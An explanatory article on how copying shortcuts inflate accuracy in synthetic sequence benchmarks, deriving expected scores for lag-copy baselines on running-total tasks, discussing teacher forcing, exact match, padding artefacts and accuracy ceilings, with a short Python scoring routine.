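# Copying shortcuts and accuracy baselines in synthetic sequence benchmarks

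## What does it mean to solve a sequence task by copying?

A synthetic sequence benchmark tests machine-learning models on generated data instead of text or measurements from the world. A short program writes a string of symbols and works out the correct answer at some or all of its positions. The model reads the string and predicts these answers, called *targets*, and is scored on how many it gets right. Finding the targets should require a definite computation, such as adding digits or tracking moving objects, so that researchers can judge from the score whether the model can do it.

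When targets repeat, a high score does not show that a model has learned the task. If the right answer at one position is usually the same as the answer just before it, a model can do well by repeating the previous answer. Such a rule is a *shortcut*, which often gives the right answer on a benchmark without the computation the benchmark is meant to test.

### Two suites of synthetic tasks

Researchers mostly use these benchmarks to compare architectures (designs of neural network) before paying to train a large model. *CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026) provides 14 tasks for this purpose. Its generator takes up no disk storage and can produce unlimited new sequences, which keeps a model from memorising them. The reported runs used limited data, however. For most tasks, they used 100 training sequences in the small setting and 1,000 in the medium one. The generator follows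 fixed rules, so the correct answers are certain. Models with 1,000 to 100,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has, are enough to tell architectures apart. In one CogScale task, "postcasting", the model receives a stream of symbols and must repeat each one 5 or 15 steps later. In another, the adding problem, the model reads a row of numbers, some of them marked, and outputs the sum of the marked ones after a trigger.

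*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) collects 16 tasks from earlier papers on architectures and sorts them into seven capabilities. One training run takes about seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and the full comparison of 24 architectures took 1,152 runs and about 134 hours of computing. One capability is *state tracking*, which means keeping an up-to-date record of something that a sequence of operations changes. The two state-tracking tasks are keeping a running total modulo 10 (only the last digit counts) and working out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five items.

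### The running total

Zuhri and colleagues print each task as two rows, inputs above and targets below. Their running total begins like this:

```
x: 2 7 5 9 2 3
y: _ 2 9 4 3 5
```

The underscore marks an unscored position. Each target is one column to the right of the last input it depends on, so the 9 under the 5 is the sum of 2 and 7. Other benchmarks align the rows differently, and the alignment is worth checking because a one-column error can give the model the current target, which is a different fault from copying an earlier one.

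A variant of this task serves as the example from here on. The total starts from a known 0. At each position the input is 0 with probability 80%, and otherwise a random digit from 1 to 9. With *x* for the input and *y* for the target at position *t*,

*y*ₜ = (*y*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ) mod 10, with *y*₀ = 0.

In the strip below, each target is directly under the input that completes it. The third row shows the predictions of *shifted copy*, a strategy that repeats, at each position, the target from a fixed number of positions earlier, called the *lag*. The lag is one unless stated otherwise, so by default the strategy repeats the previous target.

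| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shifted copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Result | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |

Shifted copy is right at eight of the ten positions, which matches its long-run average, and it never uses the input row. It fails at positions 3 and 8, where the target differs from the previous target. Positions where the target changes are called *update positions*, and those where it stays the same are called *hold positions*. Adding a digit from 1 to 9 always changes the last digit of the total, so the update positions are exactly the ones with a nonzero input. With a lag of two, the strategy would also fail at position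 9, where it would still predict the 7 from position 7.

Repeating the last total is right only when the next input is 0. In the example that Zuhri and colleagues print for their own running total, only one of the 18 inputs is 0, so repeating would be right just once.

Mostly quiet streams do occur in real benchmarks. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained models on strings of three instructions: write a bit, read back the last bit written, or ignore what follows. In their standard setting, 80% of the instructions are "ignore". They also tested on strings with 98%, because a longer quiet stretch makes the bit harder to remember. In the running total, more zeros likewise make a model hold the total for longer, but they also make the old total right more often. A designer who adds zeros to make the memory test harder therefore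 also raises the score for shifted copy.

### What the model sees while it predicts

A model can repeat the previous target only if it receives that target as input, which depends on how researchers run the test. Under *teacher forcing*, they show the model the true earlier targets while it predicts the next one, regardless of its own earlier predictions. This is the normal way to train models that produce sequences, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits it to Williams and Zipser in 1989.

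The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a translation example in which the target sequence is "Ils", "regardent", a full stop and an end marker. The model's input is a start marker, then "Ils", "regardent" and the full stop. This is the target sequence shifted one place to the right, so the latest symbol the model receives is always the previous target. Copying that symbol is rarely correct in French, because a word seldom follows itself, but it is correct at every hold position in the running total.

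The alternative is *free running*, where the model continues from its own earlier predictions instead of the true targets. *Professor Forcing* (2016), a paper on training recurrent networks, uses both names. Shifted copy does poorly under free running. On the strip above, it would start from 0 and keep copying its own prediction, producing ten zeros, two of them right.

The choice of mode also matters for models that do more than copy. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies how to compress text so that a language model can reconstruct it, and reports that 99% accuracy on single tokens (the units of text that a model handles) did not guarantee a correct reconstruction. Once the model ran on its own output, early mistakes compounded and almost every later position came out wrong. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that teacher forcing had inflated published results for methods that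 change the knowledge stored in a trained model. Every method scored lower without teacher forcing, and the weaker methods lost the most.

Some tests fit neither description. Zuhri and colleagues take all of a model's predictions in a single pass over the input row. In their copying tasks, that row contains the answer, so the model sees the earlier targets, as in teacher forcing. In their running-total task, the row contains only the digits to add, so the model sees neither the correct earlier totals nor its own predictions of them. A reader therefore cannot tell from the phrase "a single forward pass" whether the model saw the earlier targets.

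### How researchers count the answers

*Token accuracy* is the share of individual targets that a model predicts correctly. *Exact match* is the share of whole sequences, or whole states, that it predicts without error. The two can differ widely. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined small networks whose computation researchers can extract as readable Python code. Their best baseline program for addition got 75.12% of tokens and 2.73% of complete answers right. For the task of listing the distinct values in a string from most to least frequent, the figures were 82.89% and 16.45%. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1, so it got two of the three symbols right but scored zero on exact match.

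A gap of this kind does not prove copying. A frequency list never repeats a value, so copying an earlier target there is always wrong, yet the program still got most of the list's tokens right.

On the running total, exact match gives shifted copy a score of zero for any sequence that contains a nonzero input. It also gives zero to a model that adds correctly but makes one mistake in 128 positions, which is a real drawback. Zuhri and colleagues use exact match for most of their tasks but token accuracy for memorisation, stack operations and the write-and-read task. It also helps to separate the scoring method from what the model sees. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports token accuracy in a setting close to training and sequence accuracy without teacher forcing, so both the metric and the model's input change between its columns.

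These scores are usually compared with the *chance level*, the accuracy of guessing without looking at the input. With *V* equally common symbols, it is 1/*V*. The comparison helps identify models that have learned nothing. On CogScale's medium copying task, which has eight symbols, the LSTM (an older recurrent network) had an average error rate of 0.87 at all three model sizes, about the same as the 7/8, or 0.875, expected from guessing.

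A rule can also score far above or far below chance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) includes a task with three symbols per sequence. On ordinary items, the answer is the last symbol. On "override" items, the third symbol repeats the first, and the answer is the middle one. A model that always copies the last symbol gets every ordinary item right but every override item wrong, where blind guessing would get 1/*V* right. In the running-total task, all ten digits become equally common after a while, so chance is about 10%. A model that scores 80% is then about eight times as accurate as guessing, even though it may not have done any addition.

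### Where the earlier target comes from

Teacher forcing is the most direct source of an earlier target, and a prompt that prints each intermediate result before asking for the next one has the same effect. A designer can prevent this by spacing the questions widely, as Dong (2026) did in *The Kinetics of Training*. In that task, the model must say whether the number of ones among certain recent bits is odd or even, and the questions are far enough apart that the stretch of bits that determines an answer never includes an earlier answer.

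Free running does not remove the earlier target when the input also contains it at a fixed offset. In postcasting with a delay of 5, the target is the input from five steps back, and the previous target is the input from six steps back. In forecasting, the target is a later input. CogScale has a forecasting task in which the model predicts a sine wave 5 or 15 steps ahead. With a horizon of 5, the current input is the value the model had to predict five positions ago, so predicting no change is shifted copy with a lag of 5. The running total does not have this problem, because its input row contains digits to add and no totals.

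The remaining value a model could copy is the starting value, which a task often has to state. On the strip, a model that knows only the initial 0 and repeats it is right until the first nonzero input. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortcut in a test of language models. One prompt gives Leo 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol then gives Leo 2 points, Leo loses 2, Leo loses 3, and the model must say how many Leo has (12). In the main test, the generator redraws any item where the person asked about never gains or loses points, or ends with the same number they started with, so copying the initial value is never correct.

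They also built control items where copying is always correct, by redirecting the updates to people the question leaves out. Averaged over 18 models, accuracy was 9 to 28 percentage points higher on these controls than on the matching items with real updates, depending on how many people the question covered. Llama-3.3-70B scored 53 out of 60 on the controls and 4 out of 60 on the matching items. GPT-5.2 got all 60 right in both versions, so the items can be solved without written steps. The averages need some care because many models scored badly even on the controls, mostly by exceeding the length limit.

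### When copying is the task

In many benchmarks, the designer wants to measure copying. Tasklets includes full copy (reproduce 128 symbols after a separator), reverse copy, and selective copy, where the model must leave out distractors. In postcasting, the task is to output the symbol from five steps back, so a model that copies it has not taken a shortcut. Shifted copy doesn't help there because the symbols are random, so the previous output is right only one time in *V*.

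Copying in this sense is difficult even for frontier models. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings that fitted easily into their context windows. All three failed on a substantial fraction of the strings, and did worse on longer or more repetitive ones. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that a model can copy in two ways. It can work out which position comes next and fetch that symbol, or it can find a place in the source that resembles the last few symbols it wrote and copy whatever follows. The second method, matching, is a shortcut within the copying task itself. It is easier for a transformer, partly because the distance from a symbol to its copy changes with the length of the string, while standard position encodings are better suited to fixed distances. But matching goes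 wrong when the same few symbols occur in several places.

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this, using strings made of one letter. Repeating the previous symbol gets every letter of such a string right, so the only remaining error is stopping in the wrong place. Language models that copied random strings almost perfectly sometimes continued far past the end of these strings or stopped early. Guo and colleagues scored the copies by exact match, which counts either error as a complete failure.

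Being good at copying also doesn't make a model good at tracking state. In the Tasklets comparison, standard transformers did well on copying but scored near zero on both state-tracking tasks, while the older recurrent networks were weak at copying but much better at state tracking.

The write-and-read strings of Liu and colleagues allow two kinds of copying. The task tests whether a model can copy the last bit *written*, but a model can also take a shortcut and repeat the last bit *read*, which is right about 75% of the time. Writes and reads are equally common, so half the time no write comes between two reads and the old answer still holds. In the other half, the new bit matches the old one by chance half the time. Liu and colleagues count any model below 100% as making reasoning errors, so the shortcut would fail their test, but it would look like partial success on a leaderboard of average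 accuracies.

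## How is the accuracy of a copying strategy calculated?

Shifted copy with a lag of *k* is right at position *t* when the target there equals the target *k* positions earlier. Its expected accuracy is the probability of that event:

*a*ₖ = P(*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋ₖ)

This expression depends only on the targets, so calculating the accuracy doesn't require training a model. One can derive it from how the generator works or count it directly from the data.

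Researchers have long used this calculation for data streams, where a classifier labels observations as they arrive and learns each true label soon afterwards. Shifted copy with a lag of one is a standard baseline in this field. *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) calls it the Persistent classifier. Other papers call it No-Change or Last Class, the name used in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026).

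### Independent symbols

If the generator draws every target independently and symbol *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, two given targets are both *i* with probability *p*ᵢ². So *a*ₖ is the sum of these squares at every lag. With *m* equally likely symbols, the sum is *m* × 1/*m*² = 1/*m*, the chance level. In the postcasting task of Bendi-Ouis and colleagues, repeating the previous target should therefore score about 33% at the small difficulty, which uses three symbols, and 12.5% at the medium difficulty, which uses eight.

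Unequal label frequencies raise the sum of their squares. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) does this calculation for a dataset of Australian electricity prices, where the label is "up" or "down" every half hour and 58% of the labels are "down". If the labels were independent, copying the previous one would be correct 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%, of the time. The measured accuracy is 85%, because the labels come in long runs.

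Copying can also score highly without runs if one symbol is very common. Žliobaitė and colleagues also used a dataset in which 97% of days have normal ozone levels. If the days were independent, the expected share of matching consecutive labels would be the sum of the squared label frequencies, or 94%. The actual share is 95%. They prove that when targets are independent, copying can never beat always guessing the most common symbol. Copying wins only if the share of consecutive pairs that match is larger than the share of the most common symbol.

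Class frequencies alone therefore don't determine copying accuracy when the order of labels matters. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes two versions of one dataset. Copying is 43% accurate on the original, as expected from the class proportions if labels were independent, and 75% accurate on a normalised version that comes with MOA, a software package for stream classifiers.

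### Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. Write *π*ᵢ for the stationary probability of symbol *i* (its share of positions in the long run) and P(*i*|*i*) for the probability that *i* follows itself. Then

*a*₁ = Σᵢ *π*ᵢ P(*i*|*i*)

For a longer lag *k*, P(*i*|*i*) is replaced by the probability that a chain starting at *i* is at *i* again after *k* steps, which is the *i*-th diagonal entry of the *k*-th power of the transition matrix. For an ordinary chain with no fixed cycle, *a*ₖ approaches Σ*π*ᵢ² as the lag grows, the same value as for independent symbols with frequencies *π*ᵢ.

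The repetitive strings that Guo and colleagues gave to language models make a convenient example. Their generator builds a string from runs of one letter. After each letter, the run ends with probability *s*, and the next run takes a letter drawn uniformly from all 26, so it can be the same letter again. Two letters *k* positions apart match for certain if no run ended between them, and otherwise match one time in 26:

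*a*ₖ = (1 − *s*)ᵏ + (1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ)/26

With *s* = 0.01, roughly their setting, copying the true previous letter is right 99.0% of the time. Even copying the letter from 100 positions back is right 39% of the time. With *s* = 1, every letter is a fresh draw, so copying is right only 1/26 of the time, or 3.8%.

### The running total

The running total modulo *m* is also a Markov chain, but the accuracy of copying is easier to calculate directly from the inputs. From position *t* − *k* to position *t*, the total changes by the sum of the *k* inputs in between, so copying is correct when that sum is 0 modulo *m*. Suppose each input is nonzero with probability *u*, the update probability, and all *m* − 1 nonzero values are equally likely.

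With no inputs the sum is certainly 0, so *a*₀ = 1. Now add one more input to a sum of *k* inputs. If the sum was 0, it stays 0 with probability 1 − *u*. If it was anything else, exactly one of the nonzero values brings it back to 0, and that value comes up with probability *u*/(*m* − 1). So

*a*ₖ₊₁ = *a*ₖ(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*ₖ) *u*/(*m* − 1)

Subtracting 1/*m* from both sides gives

*a*ₖ₊₁ − 1/*m* = (1 − *um*/(*m* − 1)) (*a*ₖ − 1/*m*)

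Each extra position of lag multiplies the gap between copying and chance by the same factor. Starting from *a*₀ = 1, this gives the formula

*a*ₖ = 1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*)(1 − *um*/(*m* − 1))ᵏ

For the example with ten digits and an update probability of 0.2, the factor is 1 − 2/9 = 7/9.

| Lag *k* | Copy is right (*a*ₖ) | No update in *k* positions (0.8ᵏ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 64.0% |
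| 4 | 42.9% | 41.0% |
| 8 | 22.1% | 16.8% |
| 16 | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 10.0% | 0.1% |

The two columns differ because the total sometimes changes and then returns to its old value by coincidence. At lag 16, most of the remaining accuracy comes from these returns.

Several known results are special cases of this formula. With two symbols, the running total is a running parity, and the formula becomes ½ + ½(1 − 2*u*)ᵏ. Cryptographers know this as the piling-up lemma, which *On the Independence Assumption in Quasi-Cyclic Code-Based Cryptography* (2025) states in an equivalent form. With *u* = 1, no input is 0, so copying the previous total is always wrong. For ten digits, copying the total from two steps back is right 11.1% of the time, slightly above chance. *Fountain Codes under Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2017) proves the *u* = 1 case when the number of symbols is a power of two. If the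 inputs are uniform over all *m* values, including zero, then *u* = (*m* − 1)/*m*, the factor is zero, and copying scores 1/*m* at every lag.

The derivation uses only one property of addition, that exactly one input undoes any given change. Rearrangements have the same property, so the formula also applies to the permutation task of Zuhri and colleagues, with *m* = 60, as long as the 59 rearrangements that move something are equally likely.

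It does not cover updates of unequal frequency. *Probabilistic Shaping and Non-Binary Codes* (2017) gives an exact expression for the sum of symbols with any distribution, using complex roots of unity. That paper states it for a prime modulus, but for identically distributed inputs the version needed here works for any *m*:

*a*ₖ = (1/*m*) Σⱼ *φ*(*j*)ᵏ, where *φ*(*j*) = Σ_d *q*(*d*) e^(2πi*jd*/*m*)

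Here *q*(*d*) is the probability of input *d*, and *j* and *d* run from 0 to *m* − 1. The difference can be large. Suppose a counter modulo 10 goes up by one with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays put. Copying scores 80% at lag one and 10.7% at lag 10, where the formula for uniform updates would give 17.3%. The score need not fall steadily as the lag grows. It is 1.4% at lag 20, because the counter has usually moved on by about four, but 14.0% at lag 50, because the counter has often gone round exactly once.

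### The same rule in free running

In the example, shifted copy with a lag of one has an 80% chance of being right at each of positions 1, 16 and 1,000 under teacher forcing.

In free running, the copying strategy only repeats the starting 0. At position *t*, that 0 is the total from *t* positions earlier, so the accuracy is *a*ₜ. The table above therefore also applies to free running if the lag column is read as the position. Accuracy is 80% at position 1 and 11.6% at position 16, then levels off at 10%.

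Token accuracy is the average over these positions, so in free running it depends on sequence length. The copier averages 29.3% on sequences of 16 positions and 12.5% on sequences of 128, though it follows the same rule in both.

Free running doesn't always defeat copying. Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, generated a short seed string, repeated it to a length of 3,500 symbols, and made models continue the last 100 symbols from their own output. If the lag equals the length of the seed, copying is right at every position in both modes, because the copier's own output is correct and gives it the next correct symbol. The simplest seeds were 10 to 18 symbols long and the models saw the latest 100 symbols, so the whole pattern was in view. (The aim of that benchmark is to reproduce a known pattern, so copying here is a legitimate solution.)

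A free-running copier can also match its teacher-forced accuracy if the scoring rule judges each update relative to the model's previous answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models keep a running sum over many turns, starting from 0. Their step accuracy metric counts an update as correct if the model changed its own previous sum by the right amount, even if that sum was already wrong. On the running total modulo 10, a free-running copier would score 80% on this metric at every position, since "no change" is the right update 80% of the time. In their task, it would be right on only about one update in 199, because they drew the numbers to add uniformly from −99 to 99.

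### Exact match

Shifted copy with a lag of one gets a 16-position sequence completely right only if all 16 are hold positions. The inputs are independent, so under teacher forcing the probability is 0.8¹⁶, about 2.8%. For 128 positions it is about four in ten trillion.

The exact-match score is the same in free running. Up to its first mistake, a model that continues from its own predictions sees exactly what teacher forcing would show it. If it always outputs its single most likely answer, it completes a sequence without error in one mode if and only if it does so in the other. Chen and colleagues write the probability of a perfect continuation as a product,

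(1 − *ε*₁)(1 − *ε*₂)…(1 − *ε*ₖ),

where *ε*ⱼ is the probability of an error at step *j* given that all earlier steps were right. Teacher forcing raises token accuracy by rescuing the model *after* a mistake, and exact match has already given the sequence a zero by then.

Raising token accuracy to a power gives the exact-match rate at lag one only because the hits are independent. At lag two, the probability of each hit has to be calculated given that all earlier steps were right. The copier is right 64.4% of the time at that lag, and 0.644¹⁶ is 0.09%, but the true probability of 16 hits in a row is about 2.3%. This is some 25 times higher because neighbouring hits depend on a shared input and so tend to occur together.

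Trained models can also depart from the simple power. Sinha and colleagues use *pᵗ* for the chance of getting *t* steps in a row right at step accuracy *p*, and define the horizon as the first step at which this chance drops below one half. Shifted copy at 80% has a horizon of four positions. But Sinha and colleagues offer the power only as an illustration. When they tested models that answered without written reasoning, accuracy per turn declined over successive turns, and it declined further when the researchers planted errors in the history. Chen and colleagues found that a model with a lower average loss can still continue fewer sequences perfectly. In a check with models of similar size, RWKV (a recurrent network) had a lower teacher-forced loss than an LSTM, 0.039 against 0.056, but it continued only five of eight sequences perfectly, while the LSTM continued all eight.

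### Positions that should not count

The formula assumes that every scored position has an earlier target to copy, which may not be true at the start of a sequence. If a task doesn't state the initial total, a copier with a lag of one has nothing to repeat at position 1. Scoring that position as an error lowers the accuracy from 80% to 75% on sequences of 16 positions, but only to 79.4% on sequences of 128. Žliobaitė and colleagues start their estimator with an arbitrary first label, which has a negligible effect in a stream of 45,312 observations but would matter in a short synthetic sequence.

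Longer lags leave more positions without an earlier target to copy. On a 16-position sequence with a known start, only the last position has a target 16 places back. If a researcher copies the starting value wherever no earlier target exists, the average accuracy is 29.3% instead of 11.6%, because most of the copied values are less than 16 positions old. It is simpler to leave those positions out and report how many remain. The software should also treat sequences separately, or it will use the last target of one as the "previous target" of the next.

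Padding has a stronger effect. Researchers often fill short sequences up to a common length with a padding symbol, and within the padding each symbol repeats the one before. If a sequence has 96 real totals followed by 32 padding symbols, and the scorer counts all 128 positions, shifted copy gets 84% instead of 80%. With independent digits in place of totals, it gets about 32% instead of 10%.

Scorers do sometimes count such positions. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) averages its reported losses over all 256 positions of each article, including the padded ones. Models soon learn to predict padding, so if padding makes up a share *p* of the positions, the reported loss is close to (1 − *p*) times the loss on real text. This factor cancels in the paper's own comparisons, but its absolute losses are not comparable across datasets.

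Even when padding is masked, a copying strategy can get credit for unused positions. The code that Lee and colleagues inherited for ranking values by frequency fills the unused end of each answer with start markers instead of padding. An older scorer masks padding but counts these markers. For an input of seven values with three distinct ones, the answer has three ranks followed by four start markers. Copying gets none of the ranks and three of the four markers right, so its accuracy is 3/7, or 43%.

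Separators can hide a copying shortcut. If a separator follows every total and the scorer counts both, copying with a lag of one scores zero, but copying with a lag of two scores 90%, because it gets every separator and 80% of the totals right. Zuhri and colleagues avoid these problems by masking positions that are not targets, and Bendi-Ouis and colleagues score only designated time steps.

### Choosing the lag and estimating the error

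The separator example and periodic tasks are both reasons to try many lags. In one CogScale task, a motif of 4 to 10 symbols repeats with some symbols masked, and the useful lag is the length of the motif.

But scoring the best of many lags on the same data used to choose it overstates its accuracy. With 1,000 independent, uniform digits, every lag has an expected accuracy of 10% and a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, so the highest of 64 scores will typically be around 12%. This makes any model compared with the shortcut look weaker. Choosing the lag on training data and measuring its accuracy on held-out data removes the bias. For significance tests, *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons a researcher ran, including those left out of the write-up. A correction for choosing among lags should likewise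 count every lag tried, including unreported ones.

The usual standard error formula, √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*) for *N* scored positions, is correct at lag one in the running total because hits are independent. At lag 16, two neighbouring hits share 15 of their 16 inputs and have a correlation of 0.63. The correlation falls as hits get farther apart and reaches zero at 16 positions. In a sequence of 128 totals with a known start, 113 positions have a target 16 places back, and the average correlation over all pairs of them is only about 0.03.

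That is enough to matter. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey sampling, the design effect, which is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance of an average:

1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation within a group and *n* is the group size. For the 113 hits, the variance inflation factor is about 4.4, so the true standard error is about 2.1 times the naive one. With 100 sequences, the standard error is therefore 0.63 percentage points instead of 0.30.

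In practice, two methods account for the correlations without anyone having to work them out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations within each group to the ordinary variance. The evalci library uses a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, which is easy to apply here by treating each sequence as a group. Both methods need enough sequences, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of roughly 50 groups, below which clustered errors tend to be too small.

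### Measuring the score at every lag

The following Python code counts hits on held-out data, estimates the error by resampling whole sequences, and compares the result with the formula. Each sequence is a list whose first entry is the starting value, or `None` if it is unknown. Elsewhere in the list, `None` marks a position that is not a target.

```python
import random, statistics

def copy_score(seqs, k, draws=1000):
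    counts = []                       # (hits, positions) per sequence
    for y in seqs:
        hits = [y[t] == y[t-k] for t in range(k, len(y))
                if y[t] is not None and y[t-k] is not None]
        counts.append((sum(hits), len(hits)))
    def rate(c):
        return sum(h for h, n in c) / sum(n for h, n in c)
    boot = [rate(random.choices(counts, k=len(counts)))
            for _ in range(draws)]
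    return rate(counts), statistics.stdev(boot)

def expected(m, u, k):
    return 1/m + (1 - 1/m) * (1 - u*m/(m-1))**k

for k in range(1, 65):                # lags must be shorter than seqs
    score, error = copy_score(held_out, k)
    theory = expected(10, 0.2, k)
    mismatch = abs(score - theory) > 3.5 * error
    print(k, score, error, theory, mismatch)
```

The threshold is 3.5 standard errors because the check covers 64 lags. With a threshold of two, about three of those lags would show a mismatch by chance even if the generator were perfect. With 3.5, the probability of any false alarm is at most about 3% if the errors are roughly normal.

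A mismatch usually points to the data or the scorer. If the score at lag one is several points too high, counted padding is a likely cause, or an update probability below the documented one. If lag one agrees but longer lags do not, the nonzero inputs may be unequally common, as in the counter. For a task with no formula, the loop still gives the measured score at every lag, which is the number to set beside a model's accuracy on the same positions. (Targets that are continuous measurements rarely repeat exactly, so they need an error measure in place of the equality test.)

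The sweep finds only rules that copy a single earlier target. Dong describes a synthetic task in which a two-term recurrence linked targets at nearby positions and gave the right answer with less work than the intended computation. Once that computation had three or more parts, the recurrence replaced it, and Dong withdrew a measurement that depended on the task. He recommends searching for algebraic identities between nearby targets before training anything. Equality at a fixed lag is the simplest such identity, and a task can pass the sweep at every lag and still contain a different one.

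## How can copying make an accuracy ceiling too high?

When a task contains randomness that no model can predict, the best possible accuracy is below 100%, and researchers need to estimate this ceiling to judge a model. Using a copying rule's score as the estimate is convenient because it is easy to measure, but it can be too high because the rule receives the true previous target at every position and the model being tested may not.

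The chance level, the shortcut baseline and the attainable ceiling are easy to confuse. The *shortcut baseline* is the score of an explicit shortcut on the same data and metric as the model. The *attainable ceiling* is the highest expected accuracy any predictor can reach given a stated set of information. On the running total with 80% zeros, under teacher forcing, the chance level is 10%, the shortcut baseline for shifted copy is 80% and the attainable ceiling is 100%.

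### What the ceiling depends on

Let *S* stand for everything the predictor sees before it answers. Its best answer is the most probable target given *S*, and the chance that this answer is right is the target's conditional probability. Averaging over everything the predictor might see gives the ceiling:

*C* = E[ max_v P(*y*ₜ = *v* | *S*) ]

For a predictor given the earlier totals but not the inputs, the next total equals the previous one with probability 80%, and each of the other nine digits has probability 2.2%. *C* is therefore 80%, and shifted copy is the best possible strategy. If the predictor is also given the current input, the next total is certain and *C* rises to 100%. Extra information can never lower the ceiling, because a predictor can ignore it.

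Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, derive an exact best predictor for a harder case. They trained small transformers on cellular automata, which are grids where each cell's next state depends on the current states of its neighbours. In the random version, every pattern of neighbours has its own probabilities for the next state. The researchers draw these afresh for each sequence and do not show them to the model, which has to estimate them from what happened earlier. If a pattern has occurred *n* times and state *y* followed it *n*ᵧ times, the best estimate of the probability of *y* is

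(*n*ᵧ + *α*)/(*n* + *Vα*)

where *V* is the number of states and *α* is a constant that depends on how the researchers draw the probabilities (1 in their experiments). For a pattern that has not occurred yet, the estimate is 1/*V* for every state, so the ceiling there is the chance level. To avoid such cases, Kazemian and colleagues kept only test sequences in which every pattern had already appeared in the context.

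With two states, one of their models continued sequences with 54.96% of cells correct, and a reference that used the formula above got 54.85%. Both are only slightly better than a coin toss. The reference is not a ceiling, and a model can beat it without anything being wrong, because it draws each state at random according to the estimated probabilities instead of choosing the likelier one. For a single pattern with known probabilities, choosing the likelier state is right 75% of the time on average, and drawing at random is right 67% of the time. The reported figures are lower than both because the continuations build on their own random draws.

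Some published ceilings assume information no real model would have. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) uses two simulated generators of user behaviour and calculates the best hit rate for a predictor that sees the generator's hidden state. One generator repeats the previous item, so its hidden state is that item, which a recommender sees anyway. The other generator's hidden state is the set of items the simulated user currently prefers, which a recommender would have to infer. The paper also shows why deriving a ceiling from the generator is better than estimating it from data. An estimator based on permutation entropy missed the known value by a root-mean-square error of 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1.

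A derived ceiling also applies only to the data it was derived for. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, tested whether language models can infer the output of a hidden program from examples. They calculated the best prediction exactly by enumerating all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a minimal computer. On a smaller family of programs, the lowest achievable expected loss falls from 3.99 bits with no examples to about 0.01 bits with eight. But they selected the main test's tasks by length and complexity, and they point out that their reference is no longer the best predictor for those tasks. The same problem would arise with the running total if a designer discarded sequences after calculating the ceiling.

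### A running total with hidden errors

A small change to the running total shows how far the ceiling can move. The inputs stay as before, but at 5% of positions the generator also adds a random digit from 1 to 9 that never appears in the input row:

*y*ₜ = (*y*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ + *e*ₜ) mod 10

Here *e*ₜ is the hidden error, which is usually 0. An error stays in the total, so later targets include it. The table lists five sets of information, with the ceiling for each and the rule that reaches it.

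| What the predictor sees | Best rule | Average over 20 positions | At position 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting 0 only | Answer 0 | 22.4% | 10.2% |
| Starting 0 and all inputs | Add the inputs | 62.1% | 38.7% |
| Previous target | Copy it | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Previous target and current input | Add the two | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Current target | Read it off | 100% | 100% |

Shifted copy is right when the input and the error are both 0, which happens 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the time, or when they cancel, which adds 0.1%. A predictor given the previous target and the input is wrong only when a new error occurs. A model that adds every input but is never given a target is right when the hidden errors so far sum to 0 modulo 10. The lag formula with an update probability of 0.05 gives the probability of this at position *t* as 0.1 + 0.9 × (17/18)ᵗ.

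Copying therefore outscores correct addition by 14 percentage points over 20 positions. The adder is still ahead at position 5, with 77.6% accuracy, but falls to 73.9% at position 6 and keeps falling. It has no information about the errors, while the copier receives a total that already includes all the earlier errors.

A free-running model that adds perfectly scores 62.1% on this data, and no model could do better with the same information. If a researcher measures shifted copy and takes its 76.1% as the accuracy to expect, the model looks worse than a rule that cannot add. If the researcher expects 95% instead, the model looks 33 points short. The copying rule would score only 22.4% if it also had to free-run.

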